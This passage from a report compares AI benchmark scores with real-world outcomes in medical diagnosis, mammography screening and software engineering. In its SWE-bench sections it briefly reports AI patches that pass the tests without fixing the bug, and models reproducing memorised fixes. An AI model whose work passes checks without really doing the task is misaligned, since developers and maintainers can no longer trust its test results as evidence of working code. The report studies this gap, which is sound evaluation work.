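Bean and colleagues also tested whether measurements without human participants could have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions from medical licensing exams about the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while the people using it succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. Noise could explain part of the weak relationship, since some scenarios had as few as six matching exam questions, but it cannot explain why the exam scores were so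 much higher than people's success rates.

Bean and colleagues then replaced the human participants with a language model playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, much more often than real people did. Their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard when naming a condition, and only weakly predicted which they would find hard when choosing the level of care. Simulated patients probably report their symptoms more completely than people do, which removes much of the difficulty.

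The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well be better at asking for missing symptoms, so the study is poor evidence about how today's chatbots perform with patients. It is better evidence about exams and simulated patients as tests, because a developer who had relied on either would have expected the models to help.

### When a pair beats its better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathered experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It covered 106 experiments with 370 results, according to MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. If results follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen result from the combination would beat one from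 the better of the two alone about 44 percent of the time.

This comparison is demanding, because a person assisted by the AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than they would have done unassisted. That improvement may be what matters to a hospital that is not allowed to leave decisions to the AI.

People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the person was better at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In an example from Clark (2024), *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, an AI spotting fake reviews was right 73 percent of the time, and letting less accurate people make the final decision lowered accuracy.

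When a person has the final say, the pair can more easily beat its better member if that member is the person. Suppose an AI system answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 26 percent of questions, and the system is right on 18 percent of all questions while the person is wrong. For the pair to beat the system, the person must settle more than 69 percent of the disagreements correctly, but someone who always trusts their own answer would settle only 31 percent correctly. If the two accuracies are swapped, the pair must still settle more than 69 percent correctly to beat its better member, but the person reaches 69 percent by always trusting their own answer, and any correct switch to the system's answer is a gain.

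As AI systems improve, more tasks move from the favourable case to the unfavourable one. A human-AI pair that used to outperform both its members may then do worse than the AI alone, even though the person is as skilled as before and the pair's results have improved.

Combinations of people and AI often fell short when the task was to make a decision but showed more promise when it was to create something, according to MIT Sloan (2024). This is probably because two partners answering the same question can only agree or overrule each other, whereas a writer can keep the good parts of an AI's draft and rewrite the rest. However, the creative tasks differed from the decisions in many other ways, and nobody randomly assigned experiments to one type or the other.

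Pairs can also do well on decisions if no person has to weigh the AI's advice. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Pooling diagnoses from people and AI systems was more accurate than using either alone, because the two made different kinds of errors. That fits the radiology experiment, where a formula could have produced the benefit that radiologists did not get.

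### Software developers with and without AI

In programming, the usual measure of assistance is time. The best-known trial, which the research organisation METR ran from February to June 2025, compared experienced open-source developers with and without AI but did not test the AI alone. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent (METR, 2026).

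This result is out of date because the tools have changed so much. Even at the time, it was weaker evidence about developers in general than the interval suggests. The interval covers only chance variation among the developers and tasks in the trial, and the true effect might be different for other developers and projects. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates how much results could vary if effects differ between settings as much as they do in medical and economic trials. In that case, a repeat could find anything from a 55 percent decrease in time taken to a 193 percent increase. The probability of a slowdown was between 66 and 79 percent.

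METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more), but both intervals include zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

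Selection of this kind can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and that AI cuts the time by 5 percent on half of them and by 60 percent on the other half. The average saving is 32.5 percent. If the developer keeps four in five of the 60 percent tasks out of a trial, even a perfectly run trial on the rest will find a saving of only about 14 percent.

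Timing had also become difficult, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, describing the data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially. A speed-up is plausible, but the evidence for it comes more from what developers told METR than from the randomised comparison.

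Developers with AI also take on different work, which makes "faster" ambiguous. METR distinguishes AI's effects on the tasks people used to do, the tasks they do now and the value of their work. If a developer uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten, that task goes ten times faster. But if the dashboard was not worth ten hours, the developer has not gained nine hours of useful work.

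### One fixed task, two models

Researchers can keep people from holding back tasks by giving everyone the same one, and can compare two models so that nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did both. Participants used one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random, and had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

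Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, on average, of the two models on this task, and counting only active human time avoids including other work people do while an agent runs. But the pilot had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much either model helps. The 1.8 figure also depends on how progress slows over time. If people with Opus 4.6 had made nearly all their gains by the fifth hour, the remaining three hours would make Fable 5 look faster even though the two groups achieved similar results.

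METR published the pilot as an unpolished note, and its result covers a single task with a clear numerical goal that someone else had chosen. By Amdahl's law, if such work took up 40 percent of a research project, doing it 1.8 times as fast would shorten the project by about 18 percent.

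## Clinical trials and deployments of diagnostic AI

Radiologists used software to help read mammograms long before the recent experiments on AI assistance. The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again, for mammography in 1998. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, was paying for it by 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74 percent of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

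### Why computer-aided detection disappointed

The case for CAD came largely from tests on selected images. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes one such test, in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that the original screening had missed. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1 percent of readings of cancer cases, up from 32.2 percent, but they also recalled 23.9 percent of healthy cases, up from 16.9 percent. If the same changes occurred among 1,000 women, five of whom had cancer, radiologists would find an average of 0.5 more cancers and recall about 70 more healthy women.

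Results from ordinary clinics were no better. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 American sites, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. NEJM Clinician reported that specificity at those seven then fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, and the share of recalled women who had cancer fell from 4.1 to 3.2 percent. The drop in specificity means about 128 recalls for every 1,000 women without cancer, instead of 98. Biopsies rose by 19.7 percent, but the cancer detection rate did not change, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*.

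*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman, Buist and co-authors, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 129,807 read without it, and found no difference in sensitivity or specificity. Inexperience with the software is less likely to explain this result, because all the screenings took place after 2003, by which time radiologists should have known CAD well, as HealthDay's *Computer-aided mammograms may not be worth the cost* (2015) notes. Among radiologists who read some mammograms each way, the odds of catching a cancer were only about half as high with CAD. That comparison makes it harder to blame the result on weaker radiologists choosing CAD, though the same radiologist may have seen different patients at different sites.

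False marks are a more convincing explanation. In the test with 19 radiologists, CAD made an average of 2.8 marks per case and marked 73 of the 89 healthy cases. At that rate, a radiologist who screened 1,000 women would see 2,800 marks. If five of the women had cancer and CAD marked each tumour in both views, ten of those marks would be right, or one in 280. A radiologist who took the marks seriously would recall many healthy women, and one who learned to ignore them would get no benefit from CAD. Some radiologists may also have looked less carefully at areas without a mark.

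CAD was also better at finding some signs of cancer than others, marking both calcium clusters in the test but only 16 of the 41 denser patches. Calcium is a common sign of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Consistent with this, The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* reports that Lehman and colleagues found CAD increased detection of ductal carcinoma in situ but not of invasive cancer.

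### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that modern AI can improve a whole screening programme comes from Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI system, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also helped radiologists find suspicious areas.

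*Augmentation or erosion* describes an early safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They recalled 2.2 percent of women with AI and 2.0 percent without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) reports that in the full trial, the detection rate was 29 percent higher with AI (6.4 versus 5.0 per 1,000) and the reading workload was 44 percent lower. If workload means the number of readings, about one examination in eight still had two readers.

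These results are impressive because the comparison group already had two radiologists read each mammogram. But detecting more cancers does not necessarily benefit women, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm, and finding them exposes women to unnecessary treatment.

### Why interval cancers matter

An interval cancer is a breast cancer that doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing and before the next one is due. MASAI also counted cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Interval cancers tend to have less favourable features than cancers found at screening, according to *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*.

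To reduce its interval cancers, a screening programme has to find cancers that would otherwise have surfaced before the next appointment, so finding more harmless tumours is not enough. Counting interval cancers also captures failures at several steps, including poor images, readers' mistakes and consensus conferences that dismiss correct alarms. The measure leaves out women who did not attend screening, and it does not show whether earlier treatment saved lives.

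*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026) reports MASAI's results on this measure. The table combines these results with the detection rates.

| | With AI | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
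| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 percent as no worse than usual care, so the trial met its goal. It shows that a programme can cut its reading work by almost half without a large increase in missed cancers. AI is more likely to reduce interval cancers than to increase them, but the trial did not establish a reduction.

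The rise in sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and interval cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates imply roughly 75 more cancers found at screening with AI, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If both groups had had the same number of interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would still have been about 78 percent. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra detections, whose benefit is in question.

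Some of those extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have been found. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel notes that most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but slow-growing tumours can have the same features. Results from the next screening round would help, because if AI merely found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer in that round.

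Even a much better reader could prevent only some interval cancers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 69 percent of them, even in hindsight. With about 90 interval cancers in each MASAI group, the rate would have had to fall by roughly a quarter for the difference to be statistically significant. A system that caught nearly all the cancers visible in hindsight would barely have achieved that reduction.

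### Screening in Germany

MASAI tested one AI system in one country. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the results of PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites, where radiologists could choose whether to use a different AI system. The system labelled some examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the system classified it as highly suspicious, a warning showed the location of the suspected cancer, and the radiologist could reconsider.

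With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of about 18 percent. The extra cancers did not come from recalling more women, since radiologists recalled 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Among the women they recalled, 17.9 percent had cancer in the AI group and 14.9 percent in the other.

Radiologists in PRAIM chose when to use the AI viewer, which makes the study more like ordinary practice but weaker evidence that the AI caused the benefit. They might have used the viewer more often for examinations that already looked normal, which would make the two groups of patients different. The researchers adjusted for this, but an adjustment can miss unrecorded differences. MASAI found a similar benefit with random assignment, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole result. The PRAIM paper did not report interval cancers, so it provides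 less evidence about the screening programme as a whole.

### What changed after CAD

Modern systems differ from CAD in more than accuracy, as do the programmes that use them.

| | American CAD | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number of readers | One | Two | Two |
| What the software does | Marks spots | Sets the number of readers and marks spots | Labels normal cases and warns about suspicious ones |
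| Who settles doubtful cases | Usually the reader | A consensus meeting | A consensus conference |
| False alarms or recalls | More false alarms | About the same | About the same |
| Cancers found | No clear change | 29% more | 18% more |

A better algorithm made some of the other changes possible. A programme can save work by assigning one reader instead of two to low-scoring examinations, but only if the score separates most healthy women from those with cancer. The older software marked 82 percent of healthy cases in the test with 19 radiologists, so sending every marked case to two readers would have saved little work.

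The benefit of diagnostic software also depends on how it is used. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a British trial with 31,057 women, tested whether one reader with the older kind of CAD could match two readers. Among women whose mammograms were read both ways, one reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers found 199. The recall rate was slightly higher with CAD, at 3.9 percent versus 3.4 percent. CAD had seemed useless when added to a single reader in the United States, but in this trial it looked nearly good enough to replace the second reader. However, the trial did not test one reader without CAD, so part of the explanation may be that the second reader added little.

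A consensus meeting can also stop false alarms from reaching patients. The American sites recalled nearly 10 percent of healthy women even before they introduced CAD, while the Swedish programme recalled about 2 percent of all women. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. A high enough AI score sent the case to the consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than the usual double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. It also kept the radiologists' first judgements independent, which avoided one source of the trouble Agarwal and colleagues found when radiologists combined AI predictions with their own reading of the same image.

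Better scores from the software do not always help a screening programme find more cancers. In the comparison of two Transpara versions, the newer one gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent, but radiologists had already found those cancers. Among interval cancers, which they had not found, the share with the highest score was 44.5 percent with the newer version and 45.0 percent with the older. The upgrade could still save work by making it safer to use one reader, but it is unlikely to help catch more of the cancers that screening misses.

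Besides giving a high score, the AI also has to show the radiologist the right place. In the study of tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography, the AI correctly located 16 of the 46 interval cancers and marked the wrong place in 11. A consensus conference that found nothing at the marked spot could reasonably dismiss the alarm.

No trial has varied the algorithm, the number of readers and the recall rules separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The evidence suggests that better software was necessary for the labour savings in MASAI, and that organised double reading and consensus helped turn the software's output into useful decisions. A clinic with one reader and no consensus meeting may not get the same results.

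### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Sweden and Germany already had screening programmes that worked well. Google tried its eye-screening system under worse conditions in Thailand. The system checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness in people with diabetes, and had matched specialists in earlier tests. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports observations of the system in use at 11 clinics.

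Before the trial, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to an ophthalmologist, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result. The AI system could respond within minutes. But many clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, and the system did not grade poor photographs. During the first six months, it rejected 21 percent of 1,838 images.

That refusal rate can affect a larger share of patients than of images, because most patients have two eyes to examine. If rejections were independent, about 38 percent of these patients would have at least one ungradable image (1 − 0.79² ≈ 0.38). If both images always failed together, the figure would be 21 percent. A test that used only gradable photographs would have missed the problem in either case.

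Patients with an ungradable image were told to see a specialist, even if a nurse could see that the eye was probably healthy. For some, that meant a long journey and time off work. Some nurses feared that patients would make the trip unnecessarily, so they discouraged them from taking part. Slow internet connections also delayed results. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened from 200 to 100.

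Rejecting a bad image is often the safe choice, since a guess could miss serious disease. The rejections caused harm because the health system had few specialists and no easy way to repeat the photograph or get a quick human opinion. This is a composition failure because the patient made a wasted journey even though the model and the nurses both followed their rules.

Despite the early difficulties, the system could outperform specialists in Thai clinics as well as in the laboratory. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) reports a later test with 7,651 patients. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4 percent, compared with 84.8 percent for retina specialists who reviewed the images, and their specificities were nearly equal. Preventing blindness would also depend on how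 many patients reached a specialist and received treatment.

### A simulated diagnostic work-up

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a larger task than reading images, because it also decides whether to take them. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that it scored 83 percent to physicians' 36 percent on very hard cases, and 80 percent to 47 percent on more typical emergency cases.

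In the simulation described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or AI can then question the patient, ask for physical examination findings, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or AI asks for. Another model judges whether the final diagnosis is close enough to the correct one that treatment would be largely the same. The simulation also estimates the cost of the tests.

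In this arrangement, an early mistake can affect later steps, unlike in an exam that gives all the facts at once. A system that fixes on the wrong disease may order the wrong tests and never receive the finding that would correct it. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered tests including a brain scan, and gave the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO used the same model to play a panel of five doctors with different roles. Its early questions included one about hand sanitizer, and it reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

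Across all 304 hard cases in the 2025 version, the panel improved o3's accuracy only slightly, from 78.6 to 81.9 percent, but cut the average cost from $7,850 to $4,735. Scoring only the final diagnosis would have missed most of the benefit of organising the steps better.

The Gatekeeper makes some of those steps easier than they are in a hospital. It answers clearly in clinical language, while real patients may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or deny something relevant, such as drinking hand sanitizer. Test results arrive immediately, and samples are never lost. When the original case did not include a requested test, the Gatekeeper invents a plausible result, which avoids giving away which tests are irrelevant. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged only eight as potentially problematic, but the invented results are still a language model's guesses about what a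 real test would have shown.

In the study by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients named a relevant condition much more often than real people did. This is a reason to expect MAI-DxO to lose some accuracy with real patients, but not its whole lead. A lead of 33 points on typical emergency cases is large, and physicians in the 2025 version also had to work through the Gatekeeper by text, without seeing a patient.

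A hospital study should show how much of the lead remains with real patients. Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston interact with MAI-DxO, and to compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones, according to EconoTimes. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the study will test how well the system sorts patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms. Measuring its effects on treatment and recovery would still require a separate trial.

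### Image reading as part of a radiologist's job

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. The prediction assumed that reading images was nearly the whole job. *The evolving role of the radiologist* (Dhanoa et al., 2013) reports that radiologists observed at hospitals in Vancouver spent 36.4 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as carrying out procedures, supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors.

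By Amdahl's law, if a system did all the interpretation instantly, radiologists with that mix of work would still need about 64 percent of their current time. A 44 percent cut in reading, like MASAI's, would save about 16 percent of their time, and a 19 percent rise in demand would use up that saving. The figures would differ for a radiologist who spends most of the day on screening mammograms, and the mix may have changed since the Vancouver study.

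Radiologists' employment had not fallen by 2025. American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions that year, 4 percent more than in 2024, and radiologists' average income was $520,000, about 48 percent higher than in 2015, according to Deena Mousa's *The Algorithm Will See You Now* (2025). These figures count against the claim that superhuman image reading quickly makes radiologists redundant. They are much weaker evidence of how well AI reads images, because demand for scans has grown and law, insurance and slow purchasing can keep people in a job that software could partly do.

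## Software repairs that pass the tests and fail the maintainers' review

Medical researchers may have to follow patients for years to learn whether a good subtask score led to a good result. Software researchers can get both the score and the result within days by running automated tests on a piece of work and asking the program's maintainers whether they would accept it.

The best-known source of such work is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem consists of a real repository (a program's files) and a fault that somebody reported in it. An AI model reads the report, explores the repository and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). In one problem, Django, a toolkit for building websites, accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django's own developers fixed this by changing the end of the pattern that usernames have to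 match.

Hidden tests then determine the score. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some tests fail on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others already pass and should still pass afterward, to confirm that the patch has not broken anything they cover. A patch succeeds only if it passes every test. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers vetted the problems, with three checking each one.

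A maintainer decides whether to merge a patch into the program. Maintainers consider whether the patch works, whether other people can read it, whether it follows the project's conventions, whether it changes anything it shouldn't, and whether it comes with documentation and its own tests. Someone could fix Django's usernames by adding a second check in a different file. The patch might pass every test, but anyone who later changed the username rule would have to know about both checks. The test result is therefore a subtask score. The maintainer's decision is much closer to an end-to-end outcome, though a merged patch still has to reach users in a release.

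### What four maintainers accepted

METR measured the difference in a study published in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, two from scikit-learn (machine learning) and one each from Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (testing). They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the problems, and 265 of those patches had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest from late 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed.

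Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68 percent. At least half of the rejected patches seem to have been near misses, because the maintainers judged about 85 percent of all 47 to be at least 80 percent of the way to acceptable.

METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline. If the maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34 percent of the problems, its normalised score would be

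34 / 68 = 50 percent.

The division is fair if maintainers turn down good patches equally often whoever wrote them, and never accept bad ones.

On average, the normalised scores were 24.2 points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without normalisation, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 percent of problems and satisfied the maintainers on about 23 percent, or 33 percent after normalisation. The maintainers therefore accepted about 39 percent of the AI patches that passed the tests, compared with 68 percent of the human ones. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing AI patches, even after allowing for inconsistent reviewing. The averages suggest that they would reject slightly fewer, about 42 percent.

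LeadDev, a publication for software managers, quoted the objection that good code style is a matter of the maintainer's opinion. Comparing against human patches largely addresses this, since the same maintainers judged those patches by the same opinions. But 47 human patches give only a rough baseline. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be between 54 and 80 percent, which would put the normalised gap between about 16 and 29 points. The tests still overstate how much of the work the maintainers would accept, but the size of the overstatement is less certain than METR's standard error suggests, because that figure leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline.

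The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the program. This is the closest of these problems to a composition failure, because the change may work by itself. The most serious group passed every test but did not properly fix the reported bug, so the tests did not fully measure even whether the code worked.

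The reasons patches failed varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. The maintainers accepted few additional patches from Claude Opus 4, but more of its failures were only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality.

Test scores did not always rank the models correctly either. METR estimated each model's time horizon twice, once using the tests and once using the maintainers' decisions. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time.

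| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests (minutes) | Time horizon by maintainers (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 | 8 |

GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the maintainers' review. The horizons are rough because most of the benchmark's problems are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate. Small differences in the last column are therefore unreliable. But the maintainers also found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, which makes a real change in ranking plausible.

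### Whether the gap is growing

The normalised acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error is 5.5, so the true difference could be anything from about 20 points a year slower to slightly faster. A slower rise would mean that forecasts extrapolated from test scores are too high, but the estimate rests on just five models. Among those that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than the test score.

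The tests could predict maintainers' acceptance as well as before even if acceptance rose more slowly than the test score. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass. When the test score rises from 40 to 60 percent, acceptance rises half as fast, from 20 to 30 percent, but it is still exactly half the test score.

### One attempt and no feedback

METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and received no feedback. Human contributors usually revise their work after a review, and the human patches in the baseline were the final merged versions. A developer quoted by LeadDev made a similar complaint about METR's other work, saying that in practice he gives a model a task and then checks the result. A model that could fix its patch after one comment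 from a maintainer would be much more useful than its first-attempt acceptance rate suggests.

The review also differed from ordinary work. The maintainers had to judge old code without continuous integration, the automated checks that a project runs on every proposed change. However, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The study covers a quarter of the benchmark's projects and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its acceptance rates therefore describe models from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

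### Larger changes

The human patches in that study changed an average of about 17 lines. METR's *Research Update* (2025) looked at larger jobs, with human patches averaging more than 500 lines. It used 18 tasks from two mature projects in METR's trial of AI-assisted developers. Each task had taken a maintainer between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human authors' tests 38 percent of the time (±19 points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's patches and found that none was ready to merge.

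Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. The table shows what was wrong with the patches.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 patches) | Passed the tests (4 patches) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

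Passing the tests correlated with getting the main function right, as it should, but had little visible connection with the other four problems. Every patch had at least three of the five problems. Any one of them might be easy to fix, but a model has to avoid all five at once to produce a patch that is ready.

These results do not show that the gap is wider for larger changes, although they look worse than those of the 2026 study. If each test-passing patch had the same 39 percent chance of acceptance as in 2026, all four would still be rejected about 14 percent of the time (0.61^4 ≈ 0.14). The 2025 standard was also stricter, since all four patches lacked adequate tests, a fault that METR told the maintainers to overlook in 2026. The 2025 reviewers were not the projects' maintainers and knew that an AI had written the patches, and the study had no human baseline.

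A rejected patch can still save work. METR estimated that the four patches that passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original work took on average. METR based this very rough estimate on its own comparison of the agent's patches with the human ones, not on the original developers' judgement. It thought the pieces missing from the agent's patches might help explain why developers in its trial had worked more slowly with AI.

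### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems, mostly in tests that would fail a correct patch.

In 35.5 percent of the problems, the tests required a detail that was missing from the problem description. One set of tests for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, loaded a function called "get_annotation". A model that fixed the fault but named its function differently would fail before any test ran. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for extra behaviour. The description of one problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, covered a single fault, but the human patch fixed three and the tests checked all of them.

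The 59.4 percent is a share of the problems chosen because a model often failed them, though The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 flawed problems, or about 16 percent of the 500, still well above the 5 to 10 percent Epoch AI had estimated earlier. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, so the remaining failures were poor evidence of what the leading models couldn't do.

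Some successes were also poor evidence of competence. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. On one, its reasoning included a detail from Django's later release notes. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason, since a leaked benchmark can inflate rival models' scores. The pylint and SymPy examples are convincing regardless of OpenAI's motives.

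Over-strict tests are unlikely to explain the 24-point gap that METR found. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. About 42 percent of the patches failed, so well over half of those would have to be acceptable to close the gap. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. The 31 were not a random sample, but the true rate would have to be far higher than this sample suggests. A flawed test lowers a model's score only if the model would otherwise have solved the problem, so flawed tests probably lowered the older models' scores only a little and would lower those of today's models more.

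OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a harder replacement. The best score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests or misleading instructions, while others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

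If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound ones and no others would score 70 percent. At least ten points of the 80.3 must therefore come from broken tasks, through thin tests, lucky guesses or remembered solutions. The errors in the two directions partly cancel out, so the total doesn't show how large either one is.

### Grading to a maintainer's standard

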